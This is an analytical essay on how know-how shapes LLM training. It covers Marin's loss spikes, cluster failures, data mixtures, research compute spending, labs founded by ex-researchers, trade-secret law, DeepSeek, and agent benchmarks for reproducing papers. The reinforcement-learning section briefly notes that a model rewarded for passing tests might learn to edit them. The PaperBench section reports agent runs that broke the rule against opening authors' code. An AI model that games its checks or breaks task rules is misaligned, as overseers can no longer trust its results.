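Nobody can afford to try out many settings at full size. The Olmo 3 team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and ran its data experiments on models with at most 1 billion. But models this small do no better than guessing on many tests of mathematics and programming, so their scores give no sign of which recipe is better. The team therefore measured how much probability a model gave to the right answer:

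$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{answer})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}.$$

If better data raises the probability that a model assigns to a correct ten-byte answer from 0.001 to 0.01, the model will still almost always answer wrongly, but its bits per byte on that answer will fall from about 1.0 to 0.66.

Training settings do not always change with model size in the expected direction. Teams usually lower the learning rate for a larger model, but Ettinger and colleagues used a peak of 0.0006 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0003 for the 7-billion one. They call this unintuitive and say the larger model's batches, which were twice as big, partly offset the higher rate.

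Predicting the final loss is easier, at least for a team with a well-tested recipe. Marin, an open project at Stanford University, published a forecast loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the actual loss was lower. A forecast published in advance is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, although this run took only about a third of GPT-3's compute.

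The largest open-weight developers also test ideas on small models. Moonshot tried some of the ideas for its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on a 3-billion-parameter model, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide Hugging Face based on its own training runs. The guide includes a table of settings from the technical reports of Moonshot, DeepSeek and others. DeepSeek-V3, for example, started with batches of 12.6 million tokens and increased them to 62.9 million. For the spread of Kimi K2's initial weights, the table has only "Likely 0.006", the figure DeepSeek used. Another team can copy these settings without learning how much worse the alternatives were.

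### A loss spike from symptom to repair

In 2025 Marin took a training recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters and scaled it up to 32 billion. For about 70,000 steps, training went roughly as planned, except that the loss kept spiking and then recovering. Marin recounts in a retrospective that some outsiders who saw the public charts told the team it was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable.

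The team first tried to contain the spikes. The spikes usually followed a large gradient, so at step 56,400 the team lowered the limit on the gradient's size from 1.0 to 0.2. At step 72,200 it began to shrink any parameter update that was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. On a tip from Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute, it also added a rule for skipping such updates. These measures softened the spikes at best, and by step 80,000 they could no longer prevent serious ones. The team had also accidentally switched off the limit on updates for several thousand steps, which may have made the problem worse.

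The team next suspected the optimiser, which keeps a record of past gradients. They rebuilt that record from the last good checkpoint (a saved copy of the run), but the spikes returned after a few thousand steps. Switching from AdamW to Muon did not stop the spikes either, though the team had not fully retuned the settings for Muon.

Since changing the optimiser hadn't helped, the team turned to the model's attention mechanism. Attention compares a list of numbers $q$ (the query) from one position in the text with a list $k$ (the key) from another, and computes a score

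$$s = \frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is the length of each list. The weight that one position gives another is proportional to $e^s$, so a score that is higher by 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight. In the original design, nothing stops $q$ and $k$ from growing until tiny changes in the parameters have huge effects. A modification called QK-Norm rescales both to a standard size first. Apart from a scale factor that the model learns, $s$ then cannot exceed $\sqrt d$, or about 11 in Marin's model.

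The team moved the parameters from step 80,000 into an architecture that was the same except for QK-Norm. The loss jumped but recovered within about 10 billion tokens (roughly 300 steps), and the spikes disappeared. After earlier restarts, the spikes had returned within a few thousand steps, so restarting alone is unlikely to explain their disappearance. By the $6ND$ rule of thumb, the first 80,000 steps had taken more compute than all of GPT-3's training, and the repair saved most of that work.

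The remedy was QK-Norm, which researchers at the Allen Institute and Google DeepMind had already reported to steady large models. The Marin team had considered using it from the start but decided against it because its 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run at 70 billion had both been stable without it. This resembles Collins's mismatched salience, since the team had read about the right precaution but did not know that this run needed it. Some large models may not need QK-Norm. Meta apparently trained larger ones without it, and Raschka, in *QK-Norm*, points out that the best public comparison, from OLMo 2, changed another part of the normalisation at the same time.

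Another problem looked like instability but came from the data. Near step 190,000 Marin's training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. A damaged model should have done worse on both, so the team suspected the order of the training data. Its program shuffled $N$ blocks of data by sending block number $x$ to position

$$p(x) = (ax+b) \bmod N.$$

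This uses every block exactly once, but with an unlucky $a$ it barely mixes them. If $N$ is 1,000 and the program takes every third block, the first 100 blocks it uses all come from the first 300, which may all be from one source. The team switched to a better shuffle.

The same stage had a third fault. Questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, had leaked into the training data. A leak normally raises the score, but here the leaked questions were formatted differently from the usual test, and the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. Someone who knew only that leaks raise scores would have looked elsewhere for the cause. Marin had to repeat the whole stage, which took more than a trillion tokens.

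### Faults that appear only at scale

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. At that rate per chip, a researcher with eight chips would see one interruption about every nine months, so people can train small models for years without learning to handle a failing cluster. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood attributes 148 of the interruptions to faulty chips, 72 to the chips' memory, 54 to software bugs and 35 to network switches and cables. But by 2024 Meta had turned most of what it knew about handling such failures into software. Only three interruptions needed much manual work, and the cluster still spent over 90% of the time training, as TweakTown reports.

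Sometimes a chip returns a wrong number without stopping or reporting an error. According to Lockwood's *Silent data corruption*, Meta attributed six of its interruptions to this, and Google has reported such events every week or two. To test for it, engineers repeat the steps from an earlier checkpoint. If the strange result does not come back, the hardware was probably at fault. The test only works if the program performs exactly the same calculations each time, which the engineers have to arrange before the run starts.

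OpenAI staff described a harder case in a public conversation about training GPT-4.5, which the company released in February 2025. The run crashed once every hundred or thousand steps, which one of them called "very easy to dismiss", in a passage transcribed by Lockwood in *GPT-4.5*. The run also had several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. The team voted on the possible causes, and the right one got the fewest votes, according to notes on the conversation in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. The cause was a bug in PyTorch's sum function, on a code path that few users reach. Fixing it removed all the symptoms.

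The experts had ranked the true cause last, so this is weak support for the idea that experts can sense what is wrong with a run. They found the cause because they refused to tolerate rare crashes and someone read through the code. Intuition seems to matter more in deciding whether to worry. One speaker compared watching the noisy charts to "reading tea leaves", and another said that when a run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time.

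Other bugs never cause a crash. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, it had to split each layer between two chips. Both chips used the same random seed, so the two halves of a layer started with related values instead of independent ones. The loss fell smoothly, and nothing in the logs looked wrong. But after a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on tests than the company's previous 1.7-billion-parameter model had done at the same point. The team had already tested nearly everything else that differed between the two models, so it found the bug within a day and started the run again. A newcomer has no earlier model of its own to compare with, so Hugging Face suggests asking the developers of an open model for intermediate checkpoints, which Olmo's developers already publish.

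### Choosing data and building tasks

According to Hugging Face, data selection has by far the most influence on a model's quality. Published advice on it is often unreliable outside the original experiment. One paper recommended that code make up 25% of the training text because it seemed to improve general reasoning. When the SmolLM3 team tried this, their model did significantly worse on English tests. With 10% code, its scores on those tests were no better than with none, but the team kept the code so that the model would learn to program. Scientific papers can also make a small model worse, even though they seem like excellent training text.

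Others can at least partly automate the search for a good data mixture. Chen, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested a framework for this search at full scale on Olmo 3, then published it in *Olmix*. Mayee Chen developed the theory and ran all the experiments during an internship, using infrastructure that a colleague maintained. So one person with good tools and enough chips can do a large part of this work.

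Reinforcement learning also needs tasks, each with a reliable way to score the model's attempts. Designing them is difficult because the model learns whatever raises the score. A model rewarded for making a program pass its tests, for instance, might learn to edit the tests. In Latent Space's *State of Post-Training: From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025), OpenAI's Josh McGrath argues that recent progress in post-training has come more from good data and trustworthy reward signals than from new optimisation methods. If so, a rival can read everything about GRPO and still lack the data and reward signals that matter more. Training on a stronger model's answers can't supply all of this either. Epoch AI expects that laboratories with less compute will still need their own tasks and reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of work.

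The results of such training are also easy to misread. Ettinger and colleagues cite research in which rewards unrelated to the right answer improved scores as much as correct rewards, because the model had already seen the test questions in earlier training. In other cases, fixing the wording of the prompt helped more than reinforcement learning. A team that didn't know about these effects could spend months refining a reward that made no difference.

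### Paying for experiments

Companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training of the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the shares for three companies. They used Epoch AI's earlier work on OpenAI and the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

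| Company | Research compute | Share for final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The last column corresponds to $K$ in Cottier's formula, but it covers a whole company instead of one project. Cottier put $K$ at 2 for a leading laboratory and 5 for a newcomer. For SmolLM3's pre-training, $K$ was about 1.6, with 276,480 chip-hours for the main run and 161,280 for debugging and more than 100 ablations. Hugging Face was building a small model from a recipe it had mostly tested already, which needs far less exploration than building a new kind of frontier model.

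If a follower could learn the results of OpenAI's experiments without repeating them, it might match the released models for around a tenth of the cost. Followers that learn this way should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, partly because about 40% of their estimate for MiniMax's final runs comes from one video model whose compute they had to guess. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, which is a lower bound because they could not subtract the video research from the total.

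Spending outside the final training runs covers experiments to learn what works, but also synthetic training data, basic research and models that a company never releases. A follower would have to produce its own synthetic data even if it knew every result of the leader's experiments.

Choosing the right experiments can matter more than a larger final run. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 was so expensive that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and that the company called it the last model built mainly by the old pre-training method. New post-training techniques then let OpenAI reach the same overall performance with roughly $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. These rough estimates leave out the cost of the experiments that produced the techniques.

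### How teams organise the work

Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that the core group should stay small even as the company grows. He draws partly on private conversations with laboratory leaders. Many people can collect data or write tests in parallel, but only a few can decide what goes into the final model, and they need accurate reports from the people running experiments. He says projects fail when senior managers insist on including their own group's work or order a technical approach that the experiments don't support.

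Some of this is ordinary management advice that anyone can read, but following it during rapid growth is harder. At the time, Lambert thought Google had needed several reorganisations to get it right and that Meta was still trying, though neither lacked talent or chips. But he was judging mostly from the timing and quality of releases, which depend on many other things.

Lambert's own project gives a better idea of how much effort experience saves. Tülu 3, a set of post-training methods that the Allen Institute released in November 2024, took more than 20 authors about four months. They evaluated around 1,000 checkpoints and ran at least 80% of the experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters before moving up to 70 billion and then 405 billion. Lambert thinks two to four engineers could now apply the published methods. More generally, he estimates that advancing the frontier costs ten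 times as much as repeating well-documented work. He still considers compute the main bottleneck, followed by a shortage of people willing to keep running experiments on data.

### What playbooks and software have made routine

Pre-training a model of a familiar size now takes very few people. Hugging Face thinks two or three could pre-train a model like Llama 3. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people, but OpenAI's Alex Paino estimated that five to ten could retrain GPT-4. There was some evidence for this estimate, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, which is about as capable as GPT-4, with a much smaller team, using a lot of what it had developed for GPT-4.5. But those five to ten people would have OpenAI's clusters, software and records, so the estimate is a poor guide to what ten outsiders could do.

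Outsiders have a growing collection of tools. Nvidia's Megatron, which Hugging Face calls hard for beginners, has about 93,000 lines of core code. TorchTitan, a newer alternative from the PyTorch team, has about 7,000, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab built its own training software from it. Recovering from lost machines has also become easier for smaller developers. Marin began its 32-billion-parameter run on chips that Google could take back at any moment, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes restarting after each loss as nearly automatic. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher repeated the main stages of post-training on a single machine in weeks, following an open recipe based on SmolLM3.

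Public records have also made explicit some knowledge of what does not help. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists small experiments with their conclusions, including choices that made little difference. Fixes also spread through shared code. Hugging Face corrected the random seeds in its published program, and anyone who now starts from the Qwen3 architecture gets QK-Norm.

Shared software can also hide faults. SmolLM3's training slowed soon after launch because the data loader in Hugging Face's software built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The company had written the software itself and had trained several models before, but short tests had not revealed the problem.

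Playbooks are least useful for runs that go beyond anything their authors have tried. GPT-4.5 was too big to train on a single cluster, so OpenAI had to use several. It prepared for about a year, including very large trial runs, but still started training with unsolved problems. To scale up another tenfold, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, wanted a new way of tolerating hardware failures, because the existing system was already at the limit of what the team could keep running. Reinforcement learning practice is unsettled even at modest sizes. Ettinger and colleagues had to repeat their post-training stages with different settings for each new base model, and they left the search for a better method to future work.

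## Knowledge carried by people: labs founded by departing researchers

OpenAI's Alex Paino estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, but he was picturing them inside OpenAI, with its chips, code and records. If the most important know-how is in their heads, they should also be able to do this after resigning, once they have the chips. Since 2021, several groups have left leading laboratories to try something similar. If tacit knowledge matters as much as its advocates think, these groups should catch up with those laboratories sooner than equally well-funded groups whose members never worked at one.

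### What a fair test would need

For a new laboratory, let $T$ be the time it takes to produce a model of some chosen standard, $E$ the number of its staff who have already trained such models elsewhere, and $C$ its compute. A simple version of the prediction is

$$\log T = a - b\log(1+E) - c\log C + u,$$

where $u$ stands for everything else and $b$ is greater than zero. If $b$ were 0.3, a laboratory with nine experienced people would need half as long as one with none and the same compute.

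To estimate $b$, we would need staff work histories, each laboratory's monthly compute, the date its models reached the standard, and whether it trained on a competitor's outputs. We would also need to include laboratories that gave up. For a laboratory still trying after 29 months, we would know only that $T$ is longer than 29 months. Companies publish hardly any of this data, so the comparison below is much cruder.

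The choice of standard also matters, because a new laboratory might quickly match last year's best model but never match this year's. The table therefore lists each laboratory's first notable model separately from its first model to reach the top. For the two older laboratories that reached it, "the top" means first place in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. For newer laboratories, it means the top five on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests.

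| Laboratory | Founded | Where the founders came from | Money and compute | First notable model | First model at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI | $704 million by April 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 |
| xAI | March 2023 | Elon Musk, with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and elsewhere | $6 billion in May 2024, and 100,000 H100 chips that year | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
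| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind and Meta | €105 million in June 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | None |
| Reflection AI | Early 2024 | DeepMind | About $4.6 billion, but large-scale compute only from June 2026 | Beam 1.0, October 2026 | None |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | OpenAI and Apple | About $8 billion, most of it in July 2026 | None released | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Mostly OpenAI and DeepMind | $2 billion in July 2025, with a gigawatt of chips due from early 2027 | Inkling, July 2026 | None |
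| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | DeepMind | $1.1 billion | None released | None |

The figures for the last four come mainly from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a comparison of six new laboratories by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

### Quick starts

Anthropic is the strongest example in support of the prediction. Its founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked out how a language model's loss falls as the model grows. In December 2021, within a year of its founding, the company reported experiments on models with up to 52 billion parameters. EleutherAI's volunteers, who had started earlier, released their 20-billion-parameter model two months later. But Anthropic also had $124 million by then, while EleutherAI depended on donated chips.

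Mistral was faster still. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on Meta's first Llama model. Five months after its founding, the company released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every test Mistral reported.

In both cases the founders were making a kind of model they had made before. That fits Lambert's view that repeating well-documented work is cheap, although here some of the knowledge was in people's memories rather than in documents. Anthropic took much longer, about three years, to produce a top model, and Mistral, which has far less money than its American rivals, has not yet produced one.

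xAI took just under two years, which is the shortest time in the table. It also built one of the largest clusters in the world to do it, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and its successor were inefficient for their size. In the terms of Cottier's formula, xAI may have had a middling talent factor and a very large budget.

### Founders who have not caught up

Thinking Machines had about as much experience as a new company could hire. Mira Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, and John Schulman had led the development of PPO. Around two dozen researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind joined at the start, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round*. Seventeen months later the company released Inkling, an open-weights model with 975 billion parameters. It ranked thirteenth on the Artificial Analysis index, roughly 20 points below the leaders.

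That is a poor result for the prediction, though the company said it was not trying to build the strongest model, and most of its chips have yet to arrive. A lab that acquires know-how by hiring people can also lose it when other labs hire them, and this company kept losing the people who were supposed to be its advantage. Three co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and another, Lilian Weng, followed in the month that Inkling came out.

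Reflection AI's founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, came from DeepMind, where Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo. Their first large open-weights model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on the same index in October 2026, when a model needed 54 to place fifth. That was about two and a half years after they founded the company, but FutureSearch notes that they spent the first year on coding agents and that their main cluster, rented for about $150 million a month, came online only four months before the release. Measured from then, they were quick, and the low score may be due more to the short time they had the cluster than to the founders themselves.

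SSI cannot be judged a success or a failure. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with his colleague Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, a former Apple executive (Hetzner, 2024). By mid-November 2026, 29 months after its founding, it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch (2026). SSI had promised from the start to release nothing before a safe superintelligence, so the lack of releases is weak evidence of failure.

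SSI's spending suggests that its founders thought they lacked compute. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that its research had become "worth scaling". Levy added that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer". SSI has only about 50 employees, and FutureSearch could confirm from public information that just two of them were former senior staff of the three leading laboratories. FutureSearch still expects SSI to reach the frontier before the other five companies in its comparison, mainly because of SSI's capital and chips. Its median forecast is 2031, but the interval runs from 2027 to 2039, so the forecast is better evidence of how one forecaster weighs money against staff than of what will happen.

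David Silver, who co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper, founded Ineffable Intelligence and wants systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text. The company is a different test of whether know-how moves with people, because Silver would be carrying his from one line of research into another. A low score on tests of language models would not mean that the know-how had failed to transfer.

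Two older companies are missing from most such lists because they no longer compete. Inflection AI, whose founders included Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, raised about $1.5 billion and announced in March 2024 that its latest model nearly matched GPT-4. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff that same month. Adept, which researchers from Google and OpenAI started in 2022, raised over $400 million, and Amazon hired its founders in 2024. Listing only the surviving companies would suggest that experienced founders nearly always succeed. Even on a complete list, Inflection would be hard to classify as a success or a failure, since by its own account it had almost caught up technically before it lost most of its staff.

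### Meta tries to buy know-how

Start-ups lack many things besides knowledge, but in the spring of 2025 Meta had chips, data, money and a large research staff. Its Llama 4 models still disappointed users, and it postponed the largest one. If the problem was a lack of know-how, hiring people who had it should have helped quickly.

That summer Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including people who had worked on GPT-4 and o1. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* recounts that Meta also tried to buy SSI, and hired Gross when SSI refused.

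The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out about nine months later, in April 2026. Meta said that its new training recipe could match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. On the Artificial Analysis index, the model ranked close behind those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had fallen well behind, but within a year of the hiring drive it was near the front again, roughly as predicted.

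It is hard to say how much of this the new staff brought with them, because nobody can know what Meta would have achieved with the same money and no new hires. In the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, other laboratories published a good deal about training reasoning models, including DeepSeek's fuller account of R1, and Meta's existing researchers could read that too. Meta also reorganised the work and kept buying chips. The tenfold saving makes the newcomers' contribution look larger than it was, because it is measured against a disappointing model.

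The recovery did not put Meta ahead. A FutureSearch analysis from the summer of 2026 found that versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held the top five places on the index. The people Meta hired in 2025 knew how their former employers had trained models up to then, but those employers had continued to learn after they left.

### What employees may take with them

Departing researchers probably had no right to use some of the knowledge they took to their new labs. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. A file of training settings would normally qualify. People may lawfully discover the same information independently or work it out by examining a product they obtained legitimately.

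Employees may take their general skills to a new job. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets does not limit the use of experience and skills that people have honestly acquired in the normal course of their work. Under the American trade-secrets statute, judges cannot bar someone from a job, or put conditions on it, merely because of what that person knows. They need evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret. California, where most leading laboratories are, also refuses to enforce nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor. British courts will enforce reasonable ones, and in 2025 *Business Insider* reported that DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to such agreements for up to a year, which is long enough for some know-how to become outdated in such a fast-moving field.

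The line between trade secrets and general skill is clear enough in extreme cases, such as a repository copied to a private drive or an engineer's skill at debugging. An engineer who leaves the files behind may still take secrets, because American courts generally treat a memorised secret as still a secret.

Suppose the engineer from the invented recipe moves to a competitor and sets the learning rate of a similar model to 0.0003. She may remember that at 0.0006 the loss diverged after 9,000 steps. That is negative knowledge. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, expensive proof that a process will not work can be a trade secret. Or she may have forgotten the run and feel that 0.0006 is too high, in which case she is using her judgement, though the failed run may have helped form it. Her former employer can't tell whether she is relying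 on memory or judgement, and she may not know either.

A company that sues must also identify its secret, and in California it must do so with reasonable particularity before it can demand the other side's documents about it. It can't identify knowledge that nobody can put into words. The law therefore protects concealed knowledge, such as settings, data mixtures and records of failures, much better than it protects tacit knowledge in the strict sense. To keep tacit knowledge, employers have to keep the people who hold it, which may be one reason they pay so much. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

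### DeepSeek grew its own

DeepSeek is the hardest case to reconcile with the prediction. The Chinese company started in May 2023 and released R1 20 months later, in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, so DeepSeek came close to the top in less time than xAI or Anthropic had taken to reach it.

Very few of DeepSeek's staff seem to have come from leading American laboratories. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the researchers named on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They found affiliations for 201 of the 223. More than half, 111, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had an American affiliation, which lasted one year for 31 of them. One researcher was listed at Google, and none at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The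 Google affiliation is marked as that person's latest, so the researcher may have left DeepSeek for Google.

OpenAlex infers where people worked from their publications, so it would miss an engineer who spent two years at OpenAI without writing a paper. The list covers only the United States and would leave out DeepMind's office in London. The database also seems to have merged people who share a name. It lists a children's hospital, a cancer centre and Creative Commons among the affiliations of DeepSeek's authors. It also records several moves between China and the United States by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, though a profile by the journalist Lily Yu describes his background as entirely local. Such errors mostly add foreign experience that the staff never had, so they are unlikely to explain the absence of a group of OpenAI veterans from the data.

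Liang's own account is consistent with this. In the same interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas, and that most were recent graduates or still finishing doctorates. Some later authors had studied abroad, and the newsletter College Towns also found that one had interned at Nvidia and another at Microsoft Research Asia in China. By June 2026 the pool of authors had grown to 356, and the Hoover Institution found that 53.5% of those with known affiliations had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

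Several of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors hired people who were more experienced than DeepSeek's staff. According to KrASIA, Stepfun recruited from Microsoft Research Asia, and 01.AI's founding team had worked at Microsoft, Google Brain and ByteDance. By 2025, 01.AI was building services on DeepSeek's models.

Know-how still mattered at DeepSeek. Liang told Yu that the company's real protection was its team, which accumulates know-how as it works, and that copying "requires time and cost" even when there are no secrets. One of the company's main inventions, a more efficient form of attention, began as a young researcher's idea and took a team months to get working. In mid-2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers still needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two from model design and training and another two from data.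 DeepSeek closed much of that gap without bringing in people from the leading foreign developers. It had the published literature, the knowledge that the goal was attainable, and enough chips to learn by experiment.

### Money, ability and borrowed answers

Chips explain much of DeepSeek's success. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned 10,000 A100s, ten times as many as Meta used for its copy of GPT-3. Few start-ups without famous founders have had comparable hardware. Investors give billions to people who have worked at leading laboratories, so $E$ and $C$ rise together in most of these cases, and seven companies are far too few to separate their effects. In a leaked 2026 talk to investors, reported by OODA Loop, Liang still named access to compute as the main gap between China and the United States. He was raising money at the time, which may have given him a reason to emphasize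 compute, but his company has also spent years working around export controls.

Experienced founders are also unusually able, since OpenAI and DeepMind chose to hire them, and they might have succeeded even if they had come from physics. DeepSeek also selected for ability, if not for experience. In the same talk, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang credited teamwork among "regular people", but graduates of Peking and Tsinghua universities are regular only in comparison with others in his industry.

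Distillation makes later laboratories look more knowledgeable than they are. Anthropic in 2021 had no stronger public model to learn from, whereas a company founded today can train on a competitor's answers. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it on R1's solutions, while a slightly older model that had learned by trial and error scored 22.3%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, so some of the know-how that seems to have been developed in China may have come from American models.

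DeepSeek is also a hard case partly because it succeeded. Yu counted seven major Chinese start-ups building large models in 2024, and Liang expected only two or three of the other six to survive. The most successful of seven companies will have managed without whatever it happened to lack, so its success is weak evidence that what it lacked is unnecessary. The same objection applies to picking Anthropic from among the companies with experienced founders.

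Experienced people can rebuild something like their previous employer's models within months if they have the money, and outsiders would probably take longer. DeepSeek shows that such people are not indispensable. There is much less evidence that they bring their former employer's lead with them. Only Anthropic and xAI reached the top, Anthropic after three years and xAI with an enormous cluster. Thinking Machines and Reflection remain far below it, but they have had large amounts of compute only briefly or are still waiting for it. If Thinking Machines is still 20 points behind a year or so after its gigawatt of chips arrives in 2027, lack of compute will be a weak explanation for the gap.

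## AI agents that reproduce papers

We can't tell how much the people at Thinking Machines mattered, because nobody can found the company again with the same chips and less experienced staff. AI agents allow a cleaner experiment because, unlike people, they can start each trial with no memory of code they saw in the last one. An agent is a language model connected to a computer, where it can write and run programs and read the results. Researchers can give it a paper, let it try to reproduce the findings, then wipe the machine and start again with one thing changed, such as access to the authors' code, a hint, or permission to run experiments.

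Repetition also shows how little a single failure proves. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 try to improve the starting program in 555 small machine-learning tasks, with up to 256 attempts at each. It improved 175 of the programs reliably, 185 only in some attempts, and 195 never. These tasks asked for an improvement rather than a reproduction, but the same variation would affect replications. If an attempt succeeds one time in ten, a team that tries once will probably fail, while a team that tries 20 times will succeed at least once with probability

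$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

An AI agent's success in reproducing a paper doesn't show that the paper alone was enough. The agent was trained on much of the field's public writing and code, perhaps including the code for that paper.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in April 2025, was an early test of this kind. It asked agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference from scratch. The agents could browse the web but were not allowed to open the original authors' code or anyone else's replication. Ten of 646 runs broke this rule and scored zero.

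An author of each paper helped write a checklist for marking the attempts. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 items, each for checking whether a piece of code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether a result matched the paper's. The items form a tree, in which each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. Another language model marks the attempts, because a human expert would need tens of hours for each one.

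Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main test, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, partly because it often stopped early, and 24.4% with a different set-up that made it keep working. On a version that graded only the code, o1 scored 43.4%, so it was better at writing plausible programs than at getting results from them. Eight people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs also tried some of the papers. On three of them, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour.

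Missing information in the papers explains at most part of the 59% by which the human experts fell short of a perfect score. The experts also had limited time, and Starace and colleagues found that even the authors' own code was often incomplete or faulty, so it would not score 100% either. The test also made the papers look more complete than they were, because every agent and person received an addendum in which the authors had clarified points that the paper left vague. A visitor to the authors' laboratory might have learned the same things by asking. Running the same agents with and without the addendum would measure how much these clarifications help.

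The scores are out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Replicating a PaperBench paper takes an expert at least several days, so today's agents would probably score far above 21% but still not get everything right.

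### Which kind of hint helps

The contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible suits this kind of experiment, because every record has public code and a training time. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the records into tasks. The agent starts with the program behind the previous record and tries to match the next one. Its score is the fraction of the speed-up that it recovers,

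$$\frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}},$$

where each $t$ is a training time. If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent gets to nine, it scores 0.5.

The researchers varied how much they told the agent about the new record. These are the results for OpenAI's o3-mini, generally the best of the four models they tested, across five ways of organising the agent's search.

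| Hint | Share of the speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| None | Below 20% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) | 40–43% |
| Description in ordinary prose | 16–26% |
| Short paper about the change | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

This model did little better with a short paper than with no hint. Results differed for other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did best with the short paper, and DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with any single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

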